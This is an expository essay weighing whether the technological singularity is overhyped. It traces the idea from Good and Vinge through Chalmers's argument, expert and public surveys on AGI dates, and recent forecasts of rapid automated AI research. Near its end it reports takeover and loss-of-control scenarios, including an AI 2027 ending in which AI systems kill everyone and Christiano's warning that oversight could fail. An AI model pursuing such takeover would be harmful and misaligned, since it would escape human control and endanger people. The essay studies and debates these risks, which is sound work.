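# Whether the singularity is overhyped or underhyped, and what divides the views

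## What the singularity means, and what it is to overhype or underhype it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence far beyond the human level changes the world faster than people can predict or follow. The usual account is that an *intelligence explosion* would bring this about. AI systems would become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, those systems would build still better ones, and each round would go faster than the last. Nobody has observed such an explosion from start to finish or proved that one cannot happen.

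Opinion splits roughly three ways. Some people think the singularity is close and that the world pays it too little attention. Others think it will not happen, or that talk of it mainly helps AI companies sell products and raise money. Many others expect AI to bring great change, but slowly and unevenly.

For most of its history, the singularity was discussed outside universities. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that the discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and he thought academics were wrong to stay away. In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) wrote in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records now take the idea seriously. The word has had several meanings, so two people who disagree about whether the singularity is overhyped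 may mean different things by it.

### The first statements

The earliest use of "singularity" that later writers cite is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The recollection is one sentence, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's, and does not mention thinking machines.

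The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. He began by declaring that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early, meaning a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. Much of the article is about other matters, such as how brains might store meaning and recall information.

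Good wrote that the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people tend to omit when quoting him. Chalmers ends the quotation just before those words. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes them in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, along with Good's estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

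Vinge introduced "singularity" as a term for this in a 1983 opinion article. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and he remarked that von Neumann seemed still to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. A critic had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing for thirty years, so he specified that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if the singularity could not happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work it needed. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway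 growth in intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, based his account of the singularity on the history of technology as a whole. He defined it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which people merge with their machines. He attributed this to a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology is an evolutionary process, each stage supplies the tools for the next, and the pace of change therefore grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counted decade by decade in years of progress at the 1990s rate, the twentieth century contains 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or about 20 years, and the twenty-first contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460. Kurzweil's own figure for the twenty-first century is "on the order of twenty thousand years",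 a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes this as a claim to have proved the singularity inevitable, which is a strong claim to base on a curve. Kurzweil explains the acceleration by arguing that tools help to build tools, but that neither fixes the doubling time nor guarantees that the doubling will continue. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, relies on the same law. His predicted dates and Vinge's have to be judged against the forecasting record.

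### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of the claim adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

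The *event horizon* view is Vinge's and is named after the boundary around a black hole. On this view, all progress so far has come from human brains, and the future becomes different in kind once something smarter drives it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world that smarter minds run, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level.

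The *intelligence explosion* is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 others on average, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, including the first. If the number stays above 1, the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

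The three core claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computer power to 2099 is predicting a world that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They also assume that superhuman minds would not change the growth rate, while the explosion school says such minds would raise it.

Growth can accelerate without exploding. An exponential curve is finite at every date, as Kurzweil stressed, and only looks vertical from the present. The "speed explosion", an argument that Chalmers traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996, involves a different kind of curve. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes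 one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory speed passes every finite level within four years, though physics would stop it well before that.

A chart of steady doublings is therefore evidence of accelerating change, but by itself it is little evidence for or against a feedback loop. An explosion should shorten the doubling times. Other causes, such as companies spending more money, could also shorten them and would have to be ruled out.

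### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers took an intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity". He set aside a looser sense, rapid change with unpredictable results, and a stricter one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

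His argument uses three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. That is a little lower than what people now call artificial general intelligence or AGI, which usually means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a post for IEET that he would not define these terms, but the published paper does. It runs:

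1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would count as AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Critics such as John Searle have replied that a simulated brain might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour,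 since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it lacked both. He took more seriously the possibility that some non-physical process in the brain affects behaviour and cannot be copied, though he saw little evidence for it. The sceptics Williams considers responsible do not dispute this premise in principle.

The second premise depends on how people reach AI. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers observed, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning probably is, because researchers who find a learning algorithm that reaches human level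 can then improve it or run it longer. An opponent of the premise would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit, or that people's ability to build intelligent systems stops at exactly the human level.

The third premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. If each generation is significantly more intelligent than its maker, and can therefore make a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, enough generations will reach AI++. This depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase and every generation is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total levels off about 21% above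 where it started, however many generations there are. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. The philosopher David Thorstad's main complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) is that the hypothesis relies on implausible growth assumptions.

Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by "much more intelligent". He also offered a version that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, with programming as the obvious candidate, and a correlation between that capacity and the others people care about. Better programmers may well build better programmers, but whether they also build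 systems that are better at science, or at making peace, is a separate question in each case, which he called substantive and open.

Chalmers thought there was a case, on first inspection, that several capacities would explode. The most likely obstacle, in his view, was that people or the machines themselves might decide against building successors. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a person could accept the whole argument and still regard nearly everything said about the singularity in 2026 as wildly premature.

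### The modern claim in three parts

The version now in dispute is much more specific about timing. Williams calls it the superintelligence perspective and breaks it into three claims, each beginning with "imminent".

*Imminent recursive self-improvement.* Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems contribute to developing their successors; in "full" RSI, they do so without human help. On this view, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and the feedback will then dramatically speed up progress.

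*Imminent superintelligence.* The feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

*Imminent transformation* is the view that superintelligence will change how people live very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. On this view, it might bring a century of technological progress in ten years, or economic growth faster than any on record.

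One can accept an early claim and reject a later one. AI might automate most AI research and then run into diminishing returns, so that RSI happens without leading to superintelligence. Or superintelligence might arrive while factories, clinical trials and courts still move at their old pace, because *diffusion*, the spread of an invention into everyday use, has its own obstacles. Ordinary AI could also bring about a large transformation without an intelligence explosion, as ordinary firms slowly learn to use it.

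Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three forms the loop may take. In a software explosion, better algorithms alone keep AI progress accelerating. The second type also needs better chip designs, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI-driven chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so an intelligence explosion could happen on quite different timetables depending on the type.

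Williams's more useful observation is that each of his three claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The claim that AI will do more and more of the work of AI research is about direction, and the claim that it will do most of it within a few years is also about speed. Similarly, machines may come to outperform people at most cognitive work without doing so soon, evenly or by a vast margin, and AI may remake the economy over fifty years or over five. Williams is sceptical of the three claims as a package, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to their speed and scale, not their direction. Somebody who says "the singularity is nonsense" may be denying the direction or only the date, and each denial needs different evidence.

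Arguments about how fast AI is improving often use two measures. A *time horizon* is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Williams, citing the testing organisation METR, reports that the 50% horizon on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. A *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

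### Overhyped by whom, and over what period

The singularity is overhyped among a group of people if they give it more attention or belief than the evidence supports, and underhyped if they give it less. Company leaders, investors, journalists, governments and the general public all hold different views of it, so it can be overhyped in one group and underhyped in another, even when the evidence is the same.

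A person can consistently think that some people overhype the singularity and others underhype it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a 15% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2035, while the heads of AI companies speak as if the chance were 60% and most governments plan as if it were 1%. This person will say that company leaders overhype the singularity and governments underhype it, and doesn't need to compromise on "about right". Two people who both hold 15% could even disagree publicly about whether the singularity is overhyped, because one has been listening to chief executives and the other to ministers.

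The period matters as much as the audience. The same person might give 2% to an explosion by 2028 and 50% to one by 2100, and would then find "within two years" overblown and "never" complacent. In 2010, Chalmers thought advocates were too early in naming dates in the next couple of decades, but he rated an explosion within the century as more likely than not, a possibility his academic colleagues ignored. Kurzweil held that people generally overestimate what technology can do in the short term and underestimate what it can do in the long term. His example was the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000, when share prices rose far beyond anything sensible and then crashed, while internet use, according to Kurzweil, grew smoothly throughout. Investors had overhyped the internet, but anybody who took the crash as proof that it was a fad underestimated it.

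It also matters which of Williams's three claims a person has in mind. If someone puts the chance of an explosion at 15%, and thinks an explosion would have an even chance of transforming society soon afterwards, the chance of both is 7.5%. A government concerned about jobs and a laboratory concerned with automating its own research could reasonably use different probabilities.

People can also be too confident in a claim and still give it too little attention. An engineer who gives a dam a 15% chance of failing by 2035 should correct a colleague who tells the town that it *will* fail, but should also want the dam at the top of the ministry's agenda. Chalmers argued similarly that even a small chance of a singularity justifies serious thought about what form it might take. How much attention is too much therefore depends on the probability, the stakes, and whether anything useful can be done.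 The weakness of this argument is that it could justify attention to almost any claim with large enough stakes, so it works only for someone who has independent reason to think the chance is more than negligible.

Whether people overhype or underhype the singularity depends on the evidence they have at the time, not on whether it later happens. A government that ignored a real 15% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035 would have been careless even if none came. If one did come, an executive who called it certain in 2026 would still have claimed more than anyone knew. The amount of talk about the singularity doesn't show whether it is overhyped either. Vinge expected the idea to spread until it was commonplace, and thought the event might still come as a great surprise.

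## What experts, forecasters and the public say when surveyed

AI researchers surveyed since 2022 have predicted earlier and earlier dates for human-level AI, and the typical respondent gives the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds of being right. Both results come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Forecasting panels expect dates for AGI ranging from the early 2030s to about 2050. The public expects slower progress than experts do, and a smaller share expects to benefit from it.

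### The dates AI researchers give

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round of a survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The summer 2022 forecast had put the 50% chance at 2060.

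AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50% year had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 people in the project's previous round. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with Portfolio's. Its last two columns cover a second question, about occupations.

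| Round | Respondents | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A "50% year" is the year when the average forecast reaches 50%, which doesn't mean that respondents agree on it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50% by 2040, although neither thinks the odds are even.

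In the 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and North Americans in 74. People who took their first degree in Asia also gave earlier dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The move towards earlier dates is recent and somewhat uneven. The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, the biggest jump, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT launched in that interval. Researchers in 2016 also forecast dates for 18 narrower tasks, and later respondents put 15 of them further off.

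### How wording moves the dates

The second question was about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, the forecast date for this was 56 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

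Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the other question, respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. The gap was there from the start. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) compares 45 years for HLMI with 120 for the other question in the 2016 round, and notes that the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent.

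A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half of the 2023 respondents received fixed probabilities and gave years ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"), while the other half received fixed years and gave probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second. The headline figure of 2047 combines the two.

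Grace and colleagues also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human level during their time in it, then extrapolating at a constant rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation, which slightly favours the earlier date. But an area of AI research reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than machines outperforming people at everything.

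These effects are larger than the five-year shift between the last two rounds, so anyone who quotes 2042 as the date researchers expect is being too precise. The direction of change is better supported. AI Impacts keeps its wording nearly constant, and although people answer its questions about tasks and occupations very differently, both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

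### What researchers say about an intelligence explosion

HLMI is not the singularity. AI Impacts is unusual in asking about the next step, and it does so in three ways.

In the most direct question, respondents rated how likely an argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", which meant 41–60% in the last two rounds.

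That is a striking amount of support for an idea with a reputation as science fiction, but the question's wording makes it easier to agree. It assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research, so it doesn't address when or whether they will. It also uses the word "could", so someone might agree that a feedback loop could multiply progress by ten and still think it unlikely.

Respondents were more cautious on the other two questions, which called for predictions. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence exists, and an 80% chance after 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% after two years and 60% after 30. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant does not expect an intelligence explosion but gives the possibility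 substantial weight.

It helps to put these answers together with the dates. Take someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2047 and who thinks that, whenever it comes, there is a 20% chance of dramatically faster progress within two years. This person has to put the chance of such an acceleration by 2049 at 10% or more. That is nowhere near a prediction that the thing will happen. (No actual respondent need hold this pair of views, since the medians come from separate questions.)

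Few other surveys ask about AI beyond human level. Müller and Bostrom (2025) did in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the experts they surveyed expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Although the paper is dated 2025, they collected the answers in 2012 and 2013.

A much newer survey, conducted by the online publication Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, covered only 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Its definition of recursive self-improvement allowed for "little human involvement". According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 26.2% of respondents (27 people) thought this already exists, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and only 2.9% said never. Even for a random sample of 103, the margin of error on the first figure would be about eight percentage points either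 way. Under that definition, respondents could also have counted the coding assistants they already use.

Surveys ask about catastrophe far more often than about the singularity. For example, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60–80%, while others called the evidence very weak or thought nobody knows enough to give a number. Such answers are a poor guide to belief in the singularity, because someone can fear engineered viruses without expecting an intelligence explosion, or expect one and think it will go well.

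### Forecasting panels

Researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Every month it surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, explains that the institute asks for specific, quantified predictions so that it can score them later.

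In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which is easy to leave out when quoting them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that expert also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only some years later.

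On the forecasting website Metaculus, where anybody can register a prediction, the dates are much earlier. Grace and colleagues report that its median year for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. On 26 July 2026, the site listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a less demanding standard. If the 2025 and 2026 figures belong to the same question, the forecast has moved about a year later since 2025, and general AI has stayed roughly six years away.

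The AGI forecasts from Metaculus and FRI's superforecasters are about 15 years apart, though both groups take forecasting seriously. Part of the gap must come from the definitions, because FRI's also requires most of a panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which might take years. Another part probably comes from who answers, since Metaculus users choose their own questions and those who choose AGI are likely to find it plausible. Nobody has asked both groups an identically worded question, so there is no way to tell how much each cause contributes.

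An earlier result from FRI's panel shows how a summary can misstate what a survey measured. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader commented on the post that this misreported the answers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) instead reports that the average expert thinks 23% *of the panellists* will pick the rapid scenario as the best match.

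The two versions mean different things. An expert might be certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with 23 out of 100 panellists calling progress rapid. That expert would answer 23% but see no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. The figure shows that these experts expected only a minority of the panel to call progress rapid. It should not be cited as their probability of a near-singularity by 2030.

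### Whether current methods are enough

Many people who call the singularity overhyped think that today's methods will reach their limits. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its presidential panel's report of March 2025. In that survey, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 79% said that perceptions of AI's capabilities do not match the reality of the research.

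Sceptics can fairly use the first result against anyone who thinks that bigger models alone will lead to AGI. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a person can doubt scaling and still expect a new method soon. Of the 103 Cybernews respondents, according to Playtech, 54 said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 68 said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that a larger share, 69.6%, thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

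The AAAI's second result doesn't show whether respondents think the public overrates or underrates AI, because the question asked only whether perception and reality differ. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of 671 respondents, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Many researchers apparently think public concern comes largely from misunderstanding, though they don't rule out such an outcome themselves.

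### What the public expects

In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

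Loss of control to a more advanced machine is close to what people mean by the singularity, so most of the public appears to expect it. But the questions as reported set no date, and people can tell a pollster "somewhat likely" with nothing at stake. Researchers gave probabilities instead, and in the December 2024 round, 51% of them put at least a 10% chance on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio. That 51% isn't comparable to the public's 53%, because few people would call a 10% chance "likely".

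Some policy polls are even vaguer. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the AI Policy Institute found that 83% of Americans favour "regulating or slowing" AI, a category that combines people who want a halt with people who want labels on deepfakes.

Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions are more useful here, and Portfolio describes two. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. On FRI's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Wladawsky-Berger describes the panel's roughly 1,400 members of the public as "especially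 engaged", so a random sample might differ more from the experts.

The median expert on the same panel expects more progress than the public does, but much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If the experts are about right, the public underestimates how fast AI will progress and the company leaders overestimate it. If the leaders are right, both the public and the experts underestimate it.

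### Who answers, and how old the answers are

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from 10%, including some from people it had invited by mistake. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised the concern that researchers who dismiss AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who took part.

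AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good answer to concerns about selection bias in the risk estimates. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the project paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who said they had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everybody else. That comparison doesn't cover dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a complete sample might give a slightly earlier year.

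A more serious gap is that the sample probably includes few staff from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These staff see the newest systems first, but they also have money and reputations at stake, so including more of them would not necessarily make the result more accurate.

Older surveys were skewed towards early dates for human-level AI. Only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Researchers who specialised in AGI were the most eager to take part, and they typically gave earlier dates than the others.

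AI Impacts published its survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. By the faster of the trends Williams cites, the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, it grew nearly fortyfold between the survey and its publication. The answers don't indicate whether respondents expected growth like that. Cybernews published its results within the month, but it surveyed only 103 people.

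## The view that an intelligence explosion is close and underestimated

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI around 2050. A much smaller group of forecasters and researchers thinks AI could take over AI research in 2027 and surpass people at nearly everything soon afterwards. They consider the singularity badly underhyped, because hardly anybody outside the AI companies is preparing for something that may be a year or two away.

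The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent a key part of the training behind ChatGPT and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Both fear that the explosion will go badly, though others who agree with them about when it will happen expect it to go well.

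### The argument

People who hold this view begin with trends in what AI can do. Time horizons on software tasks used to double every seven months, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the data that METR revised in early 2026, puts the newer rate at a factor of 10 a year. Over two years, time horizons would grow about elevenfold at the old rate and a hundredfold at the new one. The post's author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

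Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why one researcher shortened his AI timelines in 2026. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI systems finish software tasks that would take a person months or years, though the results of these tasks were easy to check.

AI companies have strong reasons to use these systems on AI research. They understand the work, much of it is programming, and any gain improves the next product. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Random Archivist's newsletter article *2027*, from November 2026, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents active at once in August.

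If AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement should make the next one arrive sooner. Christiano cites mathematics as a precedent. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. A start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

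The analogy is weakest for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but the only sure way to learn whether a training method works on a large model may be to train one. Christiano grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but points out that it also attracts far more investment.

Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running, which AI researchers call "taste". Clark had worried that AI might master coding without acquiring it. On 12 October 2026 he moved his preferred year for full RSI from 2028 to 2027, partly because of TasteVal, a new test of research judgement. The Random Archivist reports that scores on one of its measures recently doubled about every three months, a sixteenfold gain in a year. On a stricter measure, the quality a system reaches on a fixed budget, scores doubled every 14.6 months,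 which is less than a twofold gain in a year. The case for 2027 therefore looks much stronger on the first measure.

The last part of the argument is that institutions will react too late. Christiano thinks that companies' risk assessments and governments' oversight would probably miss the danger until people were already losing control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives him some support. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Governments are further behind. European leaders held their first summit devoted to AI on 13 November 2026 and, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), came mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

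Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much the same case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. His first concern, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

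In February, Dario Amodei gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a large population of expert-level AI systems, would exist within ten years. He thought it might take only a few, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, 2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, presents the argument as a story. During 2027, AI agents take over coding and then AI research, building ever more capable successors, and superintelligence may follow in 2028. In one ending, AI systems kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger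 impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, though its authors wrote that they had no desire to hype AI.

They wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on trends, war games and expert advice. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that they wanted to fill in the steps between the chatbots of 2025 and the superintelligence that company heads were predicting. He added that the median outcome for a forecast like this is total humiliation.

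AI 2027 takes its title from the year its authors considered most likely for fully autonomous coding, which doesn't mean they thought it would probably happen by then. A forecaster could consider 2027 the most likely single year while giving it only a 20% chance. Kokotajlo later wrote that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

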